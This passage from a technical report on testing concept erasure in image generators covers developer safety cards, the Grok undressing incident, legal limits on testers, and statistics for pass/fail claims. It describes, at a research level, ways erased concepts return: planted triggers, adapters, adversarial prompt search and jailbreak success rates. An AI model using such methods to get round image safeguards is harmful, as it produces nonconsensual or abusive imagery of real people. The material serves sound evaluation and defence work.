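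The figures for real people are even harder to use. OpenAI puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in the same category as religious satire, attempts to bypass its safeguards and requests based on images. The 1.64% therefore isn't a rate for celebrities and can't be compared with the celebrity results for erased models.

The two cards can't be compared directly either. About 0.9% of attempts with Images 2.0 ended in a violation in the first card, but the rate for the same product is 1.64% in the second. OpenAI says the later findings apply only to a fixed set of prompts and the safeguards in place during the test, and warns that the automated labels may contain errors. The company has since listed a card for Images 2.6 on its *Deployment safety* page, so these products change faster than most outside evaluations of them.

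Google publishes fewer safety results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and its card for *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) list automated tests, human red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and reviews by people outside the development team. Both cards have detailed tables of image quality, but neither gives a safety score for sexual content or real people.

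### Outside testing of FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the Flux models, faces a harder problem because it lets people download some of its models. In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the company reports that an outside firm, Cinder, tested the FLUX.2 family before release with about 3,800 prompts, some of which included uploaded pictures. The tests covered child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people who had not consented.

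Human labellers made the judgements. For intimate images of real people, they considered, among other things, whether the person was undressed and whether anyone could still identify them from the prompt, the uploaded picture or general knowledge. This definition is better than a count of exposed body parts because it excludes both an unrecognisable nude and a recognisable actor in a suit.

Black Forest Labs reports that its released model has over ten times fewer vulnerabilities than other popular downloadable models, and 77% to 98% fewer than its own earlier versions. These results are all relative, and without the absolute failure rate, a reader can't tell whether the released model is close to safe or merely better than a poor competitor. For example, if an early version had failed on half the prompts, a 77% reduction would leave a failure rate of 11.5%, and a 98% reduction would leave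 1%.

Cinder's evaluation also could not directly measure what happens after further training. Black Forest Labs predicts that its safeguards will raise the expertise, data and computing power that an attacker needs. The effect of further training matters for these models because people already adapt them. The page for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* model card on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, lists 65 adapters and 26 fine-tuned versions of the model. Polowczyk and colleagues had already undone most of a nudity erasure on Flux with a small adapter.

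### Whether developers disclose concept erasure

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind mentions concept erasure in these documents. OpenAI describes filtered training data, classifiers and training in safe responses. Google DeepMind lists filtered data, several kinds of training and product filters.

Black Forest Labs comes closest, with a FLUX.2 model card that describes "suppressing certain concepts in the trained model" through several rounds of targeted fine-tuning. That fits a broad definition of concept erasure, and ESD is also a form of fine-tuning. But the company doesn't say which method it used, which concepts it suppressed or which layers it changed, so the published results for ESD or UCE can't replace a test of FLUX.2.

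Differences in architecture may also make it harder to carry those results over. OpenAI (2025) describes the image generator built into GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, as a language model produces text. An edit to the cross-attention layers of a U-Net has no direct equivalent in such a model.

### The Grok images of early 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X found that they could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok, xAI's chatbot, edit it to undress the person. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that simple text prompts were enough and that the victims included children.

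*Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports around 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, of which about 23,000 probably showed minors. The monitor's entries are not official OECD findings. The Decoder reports 1.8 million in nine days. The two figures are similar in scale, at about 250,000 and 200,000 images a day respectively. A detector that looks only for exposed body parts would miss some of these images, because "sexualised" covers more than nudity.

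It is unclear what testing xAI had done beforehand. The European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had properly assessed the risks of deploying Grok in the EU. The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online platforms. According to Help Net Security's *EU opens new investigation into Grok on X*, the authorities are also checking whether X carried out a dedicated risk assessment before releasing the features.

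Any tests that took place did not prevent a failure that required no clever attack. The failure also followed a public warning. RAINN, a US organisation against sexual violence, recounts in *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse* that in 2025 a reporter for The Verge found that Grok's video generator produced topless videos of a famous singer the first time she used it. She had not asked it to remove the singer's clothes, so a filter that searches prompts for explicit requests would have found nothing in hers.

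Several common test designs would also have missed the later abuse. Text prompt sets don't include uploaded photographs. Celebrity tests check whether the model can generate a famous face, but here the user supplied the face, so erasing an identity from the weights would have made no difference. The relevant test is to upload a photograph of a consenting adult to every version of the product and ask in plain language for an edit that the policy forbids.

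Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (January 2026) is an independent assessment of Grok's mobile app, website and X account. The organisation, which reviews technology for families, rated the overall risk "unacceptable". That rating covers the whole chatbot, so it doesn't measure how often its image generator fails.

X restricted the feature only after the public outcry, according to the OECD entry. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. By mid-October the company had introduced further limits on its standalone chatbot, including measures to stop users in Britain from generating pornographic content. The UK regulator, Ofcom, had gathered its evidence by then and was deciding whether X had complied with its legal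 duties.

None of this shows what Grok's image model retains. The new limits could work entirely through filters, so a fall in the number of explicit images would not be evidence that anything was erased from the model.

### What testers may lawfully generate

Erasure researchers who test for explicit content need pictures of nude adults, and the legality of these pictures depends heavily on who appears in them. Pictures of adults who don't exist are usually lawful to generate, though some countries restrict certain kinds of pornography. Pictures of real adults who have not consented may be illegal to create or share. Sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, and a research purpose generally doesn't change that.

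The EU has banned non-consensual AI-generated intimate imagery and AI-generated child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026. Vergnolle describes this as a ban on AI nudification tools. The ban is part of the AI Act, but Article 2 of the Act excludes research and testing on systems that are not yet on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A developer who checks an unreleased model can therefore rely on that exclusion, while an outsider who tests a public service has to check whether the ban covers users as well as suppliers. The exclusion does not protect testers from national criminal law.

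Under UK law, generating an indecent image of a child can count as making one, and safety research was not among the traditional exceptions. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill under which ministers would designate AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorised testers. The government also wanted testers to be able to check safeguards against extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Such a scheme protects only the organisations it covers, so a university group has to confirm that the provision is in force and that its own authorisation extends to the planned test.

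The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence to create or request an intimate image of an adult without consent. A tester should not combine the celebrity and explicit categories by asking for a nude picture of a named actor, even if nobody else will see the result.

US federal law on intimate images of adults targets sharing rather than generation. According to RAINN's summary, the Take It Down Act criminalises sharing intimate images without consent, including AI deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. Testing a model privately does not count as sharing, but printing the output in a paper might. State laws can go further. Producing or possessing child sexual abuse material is a federal crime, and the statutes contain no general exception for testing AI models.

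Contracts also limit testers. OpenAI's policies forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards, as Capital FM notes, so an uninvited robustness test may break the terms of service even if every image is lawful. The licence for FLUX.2-dev requires users to run filters or review the output manually, so a researcher who disables the filters to examine the model itself would need to do the manual review.

### Substitutes for unlawful tests

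The simplest substitute is a set of prompts that describe only adults, all of them either invented or volunteers who have agreed in writing. Testers have to screen existing sets such as I2P first, because those sets were not designed to meet these conditions. Each prompt needs to specify an adult age, because the model may otherwise depict a minor. If an image appears to show a minor, the tester should stop the run, make no copies and get legal advice on reporting it.

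Evaluators can also test the component concepts separately. Black Forest Labs filters nudity out of its training data partly to stop users "combining lawful features into an unlawful composite image". By the same reasoning, an evaluator can check in one experiment whether the model draws nude adults, and in another whether it draws children in ordinary, fully clothed scenes. If it does both, the evaluator should assume that it might combine them, and should not test the combination. If it can't draw nudity through any access path, one of the components is missing. This method only infers what the model can do, and it is unfair to any model trained to refuse only the combination, because tests of the components can't detect that refusal.

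With automatic scoring, a program holds each picture in memory, runs the detector, records the score and deletes the picture. Staff see less distressing material, and no stored collection can leak. But deletion doesn't make an image lawful where creating it was the offence. On a downloaded model, anyone with the prompt and the starting noise can produce the same picture again, so testers need to protect records of these too. On a hosted service, the company may keep its own copy of the picture.

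The NudeNet detector misses many nudes, and evaluators cannot find those misses if they delete the images after automatic scoring. They therefore need people to label a small, lawful sample of images from each probe before the main run, and can then delete the rest.

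## Comparing results for celebrities, objects and explicit content

When Braun and colleagues planted a trigger throughout the U-Net and then erased the concept with AdvUnlearn, the trigger still produced the celebrity in 57.1% of images and the object in 61.6%. Despite the small difference in percentages, celebrities and objects returned to the same degree. For explicit content, NudeNet counted 38 exposed body parts across 931 prompts. Because this is a count of body parts rather than a percentage of images, it can't be compared with the other two results, and it doesn't show that nudity hardly returned.

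A celebrity has one name, and the score expected by chance is close to zero. "Automobile" covers taxis, jeeps and racing cars, so an edit aimed at that one word must also remove many subtypes. In Braun and colleagues' ten-class test, the score expected by chance is 10%. Explicit content has no single name. Braun and colleagues erased four words together as one target and reported a count of body parts instead of a rate.

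### The recovered share

Rates for celebrities and objects become comparable once they are on the same scale:

recovered share = (rate under test − floor) / (base-model rate − floor)

A share of 0% means that the concept appears no more often than chance would produce, and 100% means that it appears as often as in the base model. For AdvUnlearn the two results are almost identical:

- celebrities: (57.08 − 0) / (92.04 − 0) = 62%
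- objects: (61.6 − 10) / (93.4 − 10) = 62%

The formula for the recovered share resembles the one for the surviving share in search tests, which subtracts the success rate of a negative control. The recovered share corrects only for chance, so it still includes anything the tester's input supplied. This matters little here because a random string contains no information about anyone's face.

The same calculation for all six erasure methods gives:

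| Erasure method | Celebrities, recovered share (%) | Objects, recovered share (%) | Gap between the raw rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 90 | 101 | 11.7 |
| RECE | 87 | 101 | 14.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 62 | 62 | 4.5 |
| ESD | 60 | 73 | 15.8 |
| MACE | 53 | 76 | 24.3 |
| Receler | 21 | 30 | 15.9 |

The floor accounts for the whole gap for AdvUnlearn but hardly any of it for UCE and RECE, because a 10% floor matters less as the rate approaches the base model's. With the other five methods, objects did return more than celebrities. AdvUnlearn's recovered shares were equal only with the trigger. When Braun and colleagues used the concept's name on untampered models, AdvUnlearn's recovered share was 22% for objects and 0% for celebrities.

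At low rates, the floor can change the conclusion. After a Receler edit, the trigger planted in the cross-attention layers produced the object in 11.7% of images. That looks like a partial failure, but the recovered share is only 2%. For RECE, the rate was 6.3% and the recovered share was −4%, which means the true floor for those images was below 10%.

Braun and colleagues list the floor as exactly 10.00% for the unedited model and for all six erasure methods. The unedited model must average 10% because its rates for the ten classes add up to 100%. But each erasure method involves ten separately edited models, and measured rates would be unlikely to average exactly 10.00% for all six methods, so the figure may be theoretical.

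The recovered share also depends on which pre-erasure rate is the denominator. Braun and colleagues' cross-attention trigger produced the celebrity in only 74.0% of images before any erasure, and in 68.9% after UCE. The rate after UCE is 75% of the base model's rate for the celebrity's name, which measures how well the trigger replaces the name. It is 93% of the trigger's own rate before erasure, which measures how much of the trigger's effect survived UCE. The choice hardly matters for the trigger planted throughout the U-Net, because it produced the celebrity in 91.8% of images before erasure, about as often as the name did.

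A recovered share is also unreliable when the base model rarely draws the concept. With EMMA's short descriptions of celebrities, the base model drew the right person in 4.0% of images and MACE's model did so in 2.1%, which gives MACE a recovered share of 53%.

### Why the nudity count gives no share

For AdvUnlearn, the trigger raised the count of exposed body parts from 18 to 38, but both counts come from erased models. Without a count for the unedited model, which Braun and colleagues' appendix also omits, readers can't calculate what share of the erased content the trigger recovered.

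The right denominator for the share of explicit content that survives erasure is the count from the tampered model before erasure, with the trigger added to the same 931 I2P prompts labelled "sexual". A count from another paper is not a good substitute. Xiong and colleagues report 751 exposed body parts for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, but for all 4,703 I2P prompts. Braun and colleagues' UCE model produced 897 from the 931 prompts with the trigger added. Dividing 897 by 751 gives 119%, which makes no sense as a share of what survived. The trigger is itself a request for nudity, so prompts that include it can produce more exposed body parts than the plain prompts.

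Evaluators can calculate a recovered share for explicit content if they count images and run the same prompts on the base model. Chen and colleagues did this using what they call the erasure proportion, the percentage by which the number of unsafe images falls. If false alarms are negligible, the recovered share is 100% minus the erasure proportion. The team used Ring-A-Bell to find 150 adversarial prompts for nudity and generated ten images from each. The recovered share was about 8% for both AdvUnlearn and MACE, 51% for UCE, 56% for ESD-u and 89% for ESD-x.

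The nudity results can be roughly compared with results for objects, because Weng and colleagues also ran Ring-A-Bell on the base model, where it produced the object in 95.0% of images. As a share of that rate, their results are 39% for UCE and 70% for ESD. UCE therefore seems to have resisted these prompts somewhat better for objects than for nudity. For ESD, the comparison depends on which variant Weng and colleagues used, because one variant's nudity result is above 70% and the other's is below it. The two studies also used different detectors, so a small difference would mean little.

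### Large percentages over small counts

Braun and colleagues report that the trigger increased the number of exposed body parts by 1,475% for RECE and by 316% for ESD. The final counts were nearly identical, at 819 for RECE and 820 for ESD. The percentages differ because RECE had left 52 body parts before the tampering and ESD had left 197. For the same final count, reporting the percentage increase makes a model with more effective erasure look more vulnerable. If RECE had left only 26 body parts, its increase to 819 would have been 3,050%.

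Similar percentages can also describe very different absolute increases. A trigger in the text encoder raised AdvUnlearn's body-part count by 45 (250%), and one in the cross-attention layers raised ESD's by 568 (288%).

Small counts also vary by chance, and these vary more than their size suggests because one image can contain several exposed body parts. If each image that NudeNet flagged showed three, AdvUnlearn's rise from 18 to 38 exposed parts would be a rise from 6 images to about 13, out of 931. Changing the random seeds alone might produce a difference that large.

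Reductions can mislead in the same way. Xiong and colleagues report that their method, Semantic Surgery, left more than 98% less nudity than SAFREE, which also steers the model while it runs. The count was 751 for the unedited model, 82 for SAFREE and 1 for Semantic Surgery. SAFREE therefore removed 89% of the nudity and left 10.9%, while Semantic Surgery left 0.1%. That is a real improvement, but the reduction relative to SAFREE could be just as large if SAFREE had removed almost nothing.

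### Variation within each category

Weng and colleagues found that automobiles were the hardest of their ten objects to erase with every method they tested. Xiong and colleagues tested the same ten classes, using OWL-ViT as the detector, and found a more complicated pattern. Their prompts included both plain class names and descriptions written by ChatGPT, such as one of a sleek jetliner for "airplane". The table gives the recovered share for the description prompts in six of these classes, with the detector's floor taken as zero.

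| Object | Base model's rate (%) | UCE, share (%) | ESD-u, share (%) | Concept Ablation, share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 70 | 49 | 34 | 26 |
| Automobile | 84 | 64 | 76 | 29 |
| Cat | 98 | 6 | 27 | 43 |
| Deer | 96 | 2 | 33 | 71 |
| Dog | 92 | 33 | 43 | 72 |
| Frog | 88 | 5 | 23 | 27 |

UCE and ESD-u erased automobiles less well than any other object here, but Concept Ablation erased them better than it erased cats, deer or dogs. How hard an object is to erase therefore depends partly on the method. It also depends on the prompt, since UCE produced no automobiles when the prompt used the plain name. The underlying rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests only about 50 images per class, so differences of ten points could be due to chance.

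Damage to other concepts also depends on which object is erased. After ESD-u erased "automobile", the model generated the other nine classes about as well as before. After it erased "deer", the average score for the other nine fell from 86% to 71%.

Celebrity tests show only some of this variation because researchers choose people whom the base model draws well. Even so, results differ widely from person to person. When Braun and colleagues used ESD-x to erase five people from one model, the model still produced Bruce Willis in 72.8% of images and Bob Dylan in 10.0%. The unedited model had produced each of them more than 90% of the time.

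For explicit content, the results depend on whether the prompts describe men or women. In Xiong and colleagues' test, NudeNet counted 10% as many exposed female breasts after erasure with UCE as in the unedited model's images, but 37% as many exposed male breasts. For MACE, the figures were 11% and 30%. Many companies allow bare male chests, so the higher male figures may be acceptable, but a prompt set with more men would make both methods look weaker.

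Chen and colleagues also compared how much each method reduced the appearance of breasts, genitals and buttocks with how much it reduced that of feet, armpits and bellies. AdvUnlearn reduced the explicit parts by 10 percentage points more than the non-explicit ones. SalUn reduced the non-explicit parts by 6 points more, and the researchers think it had come to associate the whole human body with nudity.

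### Erasing many concepts at once

Most of the results so far come from models with one concept erased, but a developer who receives requests from many people has to erase all of those people from the same model. Braun and colleagues tested both cases. In this table, the single-person figures are averages over ten models, and the five-person figures come from one set of five. Nobody had tampered with any of these models.

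| Method | Erased people still drawn: one erased (%) | Erased people still drawn: five erased (%) | Other celebrities drawn: one erased (%) | Other celebrities drawn: five erased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.4 | 0.3 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| MACE | 1.9 | 0.1 | 91.3 | 90.4 |
| ESD-x | 0.8 | 32.0 | 81.7 | 76.8 |
| RECE | 0.1 | 0.0 | 70.9 | 20.0 |
| Receler | 0.1 | 7.8 | 67.4 | 16.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0 | 4.5 | 91.7 | 33.6 |

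Models treated with RECE, Receler and AdvUnlearn, the three methods that look for adversarial inputs, lost most of their ability to generate other celebrities after only five erasures, although AdvUnlearn had shown no damage after one. Different settings might reduce the damage, but Braun and colleagues expect that weaker erasure would also leave more of the triggers working.

UCE coped well with five people but not with a hundred. Xiong and colleagues compared methods on 1, 5, 10 and 100 erased celebrities, with another 100 to be retained, and combined the two results in a harmonic mean:

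score = 2 / [1 / (1 − rate for erased people) + 1 / (rate for retained people)]

With 100 people erased, Semantic Surgery scored 0.965, MACE 0.892, UCE 0.554 and Receler 0.441. Most of the figures for the other methods come from the MACE paper, so the developers of two of the methods produced this comparison.

The combined score doesn't distinguish failed erasure from damage to other celebrities. UCE's 0.554 could mean that it erased every targeted celebrity but kept only 38% of the others, or that it kept all the others but erased only 38% of the targets. Its general image quality fell sharply once it had erased ten or more people, which suggests that damage caused the low score. Evaluators should report the two rates separately.

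Tu and colleagues erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four explicit terms from the same model, so differences between models don't affect the comparison. After erasure with SPM, a method that adds small adapters, the celebrities still appeared in 10% of images and the objects in 65%. NudeNet still detected 639 exposed body parts in images generated from I2P prompts. Xiong and colleagues report 751 for the unedited model, so about 85% remained if Tu and colleagues used the full set of prompts.

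Erasing the other 60 concepts seems to have had little effect on the removal of nudity. For UCE, Tu and colleagues counted 163 exposed body parts in the mixed test, while Xiong and colleagues counted 165 after erasing only explicit terms. MACE's count was somewhat higher in the mixed test, at 158 compared with 123.

It is harder to tell which category the erasure damaged more. Tu and colleagues' MACE model drew 78.5% of the retained celebrities correctly but only 50.6% of the retained objects. They don't give the unedited model's rates, so part of that gap may have existed before the erasure.

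### What each category's test set needs

A test set needs enough concepts for the average to mean something, and testers can estimate how many from the variation between concepts. If s is the standard deviation between concepts and n is the number of concepts, the standard error of the average is roughly

s / √n

when there are plenty of images per concept. For the five people erased with ESD-x, s is about 27 percentage points, and UCE's six object shares have almost the same spread. Ten concepts would then give a standard error of about 8 points, and fifty would give about 4. With a fixed budget of 2,500 images, fifty people with 50 images each are much more informative than ten people with 250 each.

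The main obstacle is the time the erasures take. UCE takes about 30 seconds per concept on Braun and colleagues' hardware, so fifty separate erasures take 25 minutes. Even the fast version of AdvUnlearn takes up to seven hours per concept, or up to 350 hours for fifty. An evaluator who has time for only ten concepts should publish the result for each one, because the average will be imprecise.

Fifty celebrities is a reasonable target. The evaluator should sample them at random from bands of base-model accuracy, such as 50–70%, 70–90% and above 90%, and report the bands separately. Celebrities the base model generates less accurately need more images, because halving the base model's accuracy roughly doubles the error in the recovered share. The retained set should include the people the classifier most often confuses with each erased person. It should also include the prompt "a person",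 because images for that prompt get worse when many celebrities are erased. Evaluators should also repeat the test after erasing as many people together as the developer expects to remove.

The evaluator should choose a similar number of object classes before seeing how well any of them can be erased, and make a written list of what counts as an example of each. For "automobile", the erased set could include taxis and jeeps, and the retained set could include trucks, buses and the word "vehicle". The ten classes that Weng and colleagues used include both automobiles and trucks, but no class that is similarly close to deer. The evaluator should also measure the chance floor for each object.

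For explicit content, the evaluator samples prompts instead of names. Around 500 prompts that reliably produce adult nudity in the base model would keep the standard error of the recovered share below about 2.5 percentage points, if the prompts are varied enough. They should cover men and women, and photographs and paintings, and come from several sources. In Chen and colleagues' test, which combined nudity with violence and horror, MACE removed 10% of the unsafe images for prompts from the forum 4chan and 67% for prompts built from templates. The retained set should contain whatever the company's policy allows, such as adults in swimwear, bare feet and medical drawings. The evaluator should count images rather than body parts, and run every prompt on the base model as well.

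## Setting the conditions for a pass or a fail

Most erasure papers report a rate for each method and leave readers to decide whether it is low enough. A rate of 0.1% may be acceptable on a hosted service that limits each user to ten pictures, but not for a model that anyone can download and use to generate as many as they like. An evaluator who wants to declare a pass or a fail therefore has to write down the acceptable rate and the conditions it applies to before the test.

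### The form of the claim

A claim that a test can confirm or refute has this form:

*With this access, this search budget and this detector, the concept appears in at most p of the images, at 95% confidence, while retention stays above r.*

For a hosted service with a prompt box, a developer might set two conditions for a pass. First, a tester who may try 1,000 prompts for each erased celebrity gets a recognisable picture of that celebrity in at most 1% of images, according to judges who have not seen the prompts. Second, the model still draws other celebrities at least 90% as often as the base model does. The tester uses the 1,000 tries to find the best prompt, then generates a new batch of images with it. Only the new batch counts towards the 1%, because the prompt may have done best in the search partly by luck.

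*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is about attempts to make language models break their rules, but its argument also applies to image generators. An attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, which depends on what the attacker wants, what the attacker may do and what counts as success. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of probability (conceptual coherence) and each estimates its own probability accurately (measurement validity). A drug trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first condition.

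The closest example in the erasure literature is *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu generated 1,500 images from each erased version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and calculated an exact 95% confidence interval for the share in which NudeNet detected nudity. Zhu then repeated the measurement with the I2P prompts labelled "sexual".

| Model | Explicit prompts (%) | I2P "sexual" prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
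| Unedited | 88.2 | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 85.5 | 14.1 |
| UCE | 16.4 | at least 8.0 |
| ESD | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| RECE | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With a limit of 20%, Safe Latent Diffusion would fail on the first set of prompts and pass on the second, so whoever makes the claim has to state which prompts the tester may use. They also have to name the detector. Zhu scored the images again with two other classifiers, and the methods ranked in the same order under all three. But one of the two flagged 29% to 99% of images where NudeNet flagged 0.8% to 18%. Zhu concludes that both the rate and the ranking are robust to the choice of detector, but these figures support only the conclusion about the ranking.

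### What to fix before the test

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for people who test image classifiers, lists mistakes that can invalidate an evaluation. It asks evaluators to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities precisely, and to report the model's accuracy when it isn't under attack. Retention is the equivalent of that accuracy in an erasure test.

Evaluators should first run every probe on the base model and set a minimum rate, such as 80%, at which it must produce the concept. If the base model falls short, they should drop the concept from the test. They then run the same probes on a negative control, which must produce the concept at a rate clearly below the limit p. Otherwise, no erasure method could reasonably meet the limit on that access path, and evaluators have to raise p or drop the path from the claim.

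The tester also has to know which erasure method the developer used and adapt the search to it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) takes this approach with thirteen published defences for image classifiers. For each one, it looks in the original paper for reasons the defence might fail, builds an attack around those reasons, and revises the attack based on the results. It argues that a convincing claim of robustness needs a test of this kind, not that the defences are worthless.

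*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks on language models with attacks that adapt to the defence. With adaptation, the strongest attack's average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one model, and the gap on a second model was 11.5 percentage points. The size of the gap is uncertain because the adaptive attacks used only 40 cases, which the researchers had picked as vulnerable. Adaptation also matters in erasure tests, since Textual Inversion failed against Negative Prompt until Pham and colleagues adapted it.

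The search budget, meaning the number of queries an attacker can make, can alone determine whether a method passes or fails. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) erased sexual content from a fast version of Stable Diffusion and then varied this budget. TraSCE, in the table below, is an erasure method that needs no training.

| Method | Success rate, 100 queries (%) | Success rate, 10,000 queries (%) | Highest of five runs at 10,000 (%) |
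|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| TraSCE | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| UCE | 0 | 65 | 80 |

A developer who stopped at 100 queries would have reported three perfect erasures. False alarms also increase with the number of queries, but they are unlikely to explain most of UCE's 65%, because ESD reached only 8% with the same budget. All three rates were still rising at 10,000 queries, so the results don't support any claim about a larger budget. Evaluators should publish the rate at several budgets so readers can see whether it has levelled off.

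Mansi and colleagues propose a certificate that does not depend on how long someone searched. They sample embeddings from a defined neighbourhood around the concept's embedding and calculate an upper limit on the probability that the concept appears, allowing for sampling error and classifier mistakes. On average, these limits exceed standard attack success rates by 16.2%. The probability is an average over the sampled embeddings, although the paper describes the limit as holding over the whole neighbourhood. A single embedding could produce the concept every time and hardly change that average. The certificate therefore covers typical variations on a concept, and testers still have to search for the worst variation.

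Finally, the evaluator has to report results for the worst access path and the worst concept as well as the mean. When Weng and colleagues ran the prompt search Ring-A-Bell on Receler models, the erased object appeared in 14.8% of images on average, but the rate ranged from zero for cats, deer and horses to 78.9% for automobiles. A user can choose which concept to generate and which path to use, and a low average across other people does not help an actor who asked to be erased. However, the highest of fifty measured rates is partly high by chance, so the evaluator should test the worst concept again with new images and publish both results.

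### How many images a bound needs

Suppose a tester generates 250 images and the detector finds the concept in none of them. The true rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent images would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 250 images this gives 1.2%, so the test can support a claim of "at most 2%" but not one of "at most 1%". A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 images without a single success. Even one or two detections raise the requirement considerably:

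| Images in which the detector found the concept | Upper bound from 250 images (%) | Images needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 10,500 |

These bounds are one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is that the true rate is above the bound, which is the error that matters for a pass. With no successes, a two-sided 95% interval has an upper limit of about 3.7/n, or 1.5% for 250 images. Zhu uses two-sided intervals for models that produced the concept and the one-sided 3/n for those that didn't, so a paper should state which kind of bound each figure is.

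Detector errors limit what these bounds can show. A detector with 99.8% specificity would raise about six false alarms in 3,000 images, enough to push the bound to 0.4% even if the model had no trace of the concept, so people have to check every flagged image. Images that the detector misses make the uncorrected bound too low. With a sensitivity of 57%, like NudeNet's on generated nudes, no detections in 250 images would give a bound of 2.1% instead of 1.2%.

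Two models' detectors can be equally accurate overall and still report different failure rates for models that fail equally often. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each break the rules half the time, and a judge scores both with 80% accuracy. The judge misses more violations on one system and raises more false alarms on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

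A claim that covers fifty celebrities needs even more images. If the evaluator calculates a separate 95% bound for each person, two or three of the fifty bounds will be too low by chance. The evaluator can instead calculate each bound at 99.9% confidence, so that all fifty hold at once at least 95% of the time. Showing a rate of at most 1% then takes about 690 images per person without a success, compared with 300 for a claim about one person.

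Retention also needs a lower bound. If the erased model draws 90 of 100 retained concepts correctly, its true retention could be as low as 84%. The evaluator also has to fix the number of images in advance, because generating more until the bound looks good will lead to too many passes.

### Repeated tries

People who want a particular picture rarely stop after one attempt. If each image shows the concept with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

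1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model generates the erased concept in 1% of images, a user has a 63% chance of getting it within 100 tries. At 0.1%, the chance is about 10% in 100 tries and 63% in 1,000. A developer who wants the chance over 100 tries to be below 5% needs a rate of about 0.05% per image, and has to test about 5,800 images without the concept appearing to demonstrate it. The developer of a hosted service can limit the number of tries and calculate the acceptable rate from that limit. On a downloaded model, a user who keeps trying will eventually get the concept at any fixed rate above zero.

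Papers often compare success rates measured with different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack on a language model and 31% for a rival. The study generated 392 responses to each request for its own attack and kept the most promising one, but generated only one response for the rival. With 392 tries, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

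One study resampled plain, unmodified requests 50 times each at a high-randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. That is close to the 88% another study reports for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model, though the two studies used different judges. An erasure test needs the same baseline. If a prompt search produces the concept in 60% of cases after 500 attempts, the evaluator should also prompt the model with the concept's plain name 500 times and report how often that succeeds.

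An average rate can also hide which prompts are dangerous. Suppose two erased models both have an average rate of 1%. In the first, every prompt works 1% of the time. In the second, one prompt in 100 works every time and the others never do. Someone who picks a prompt at random and repeats it 100 times has a 63% chance of success with the first model and a 1% chance with the second. But someone who tries every prompt once on the second model will find the one that works, and can then use it for every picture. The evaluator should publish the rate for each prompt as well as the average.

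### Correlated images

The formula for the upper bound assumes independent images, but pictures of the same person are not independent. If an edit fails for one actor, it will probably fail in many of that actor's images. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of images by a design effect:

effective number = N / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

N is the total number of images, m is the number per person, and ρ is the correlation between images of the same person. Braun and colleagues tested ten celebrities with 250 images each. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 249 × 0.1 = 25.9, so the 2,500 images are equivalent to about 97 independent ones. If none of them showed the erased person, the upper bound would be about 3%, compared with 0.12% for 2,500 independent images.

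More images of the same ten people would hardly help, because at this correlation the effective number of images cannot exceed 10/0.1 = 100. Fifty people with 50 images each also make 2,500 images, but their effective number is about 424.

A correlation of 0.1 may be too low. The variation between classes in Weng and colleagues' results for Receler implies about 0.17 for plain prompts and 0.34 for learned embeddings fitted on the erased model. With the learned embeddings, their 1,500 images provide only about as much information as 30 independent ones. When a test finds no successes, the evaluator can't estimate the correlation from it and has to use a value from an earlier test.

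A developer who wants to make a claim about celebrities in general can count people instead of images. If a probe recovers none of ten randomly chosen people, up to 26% of similar people could still be recoverable. To lower that figure to 5%, the developer needs the probe to recover none of 59 people.

### Three verdicts

A model **fails** if the test shows that it is outside the limits. This happens when the lower bound on the concept's rate is above p on at least one access path that the claim covers, or when the upper bound on retention is below r. Good results on other paths don't offset a failure on one.

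A **pass for the stated access only** means that the upper bound is below p on every path in the claim and the lower bound on retention is above r. The verdict has to state its conditions, for example "Passed for users who can type prompts, up to 1,000 attempts". That pass does not cover someone who downloads the weights, and it no longer holds once anyone trains the model further.

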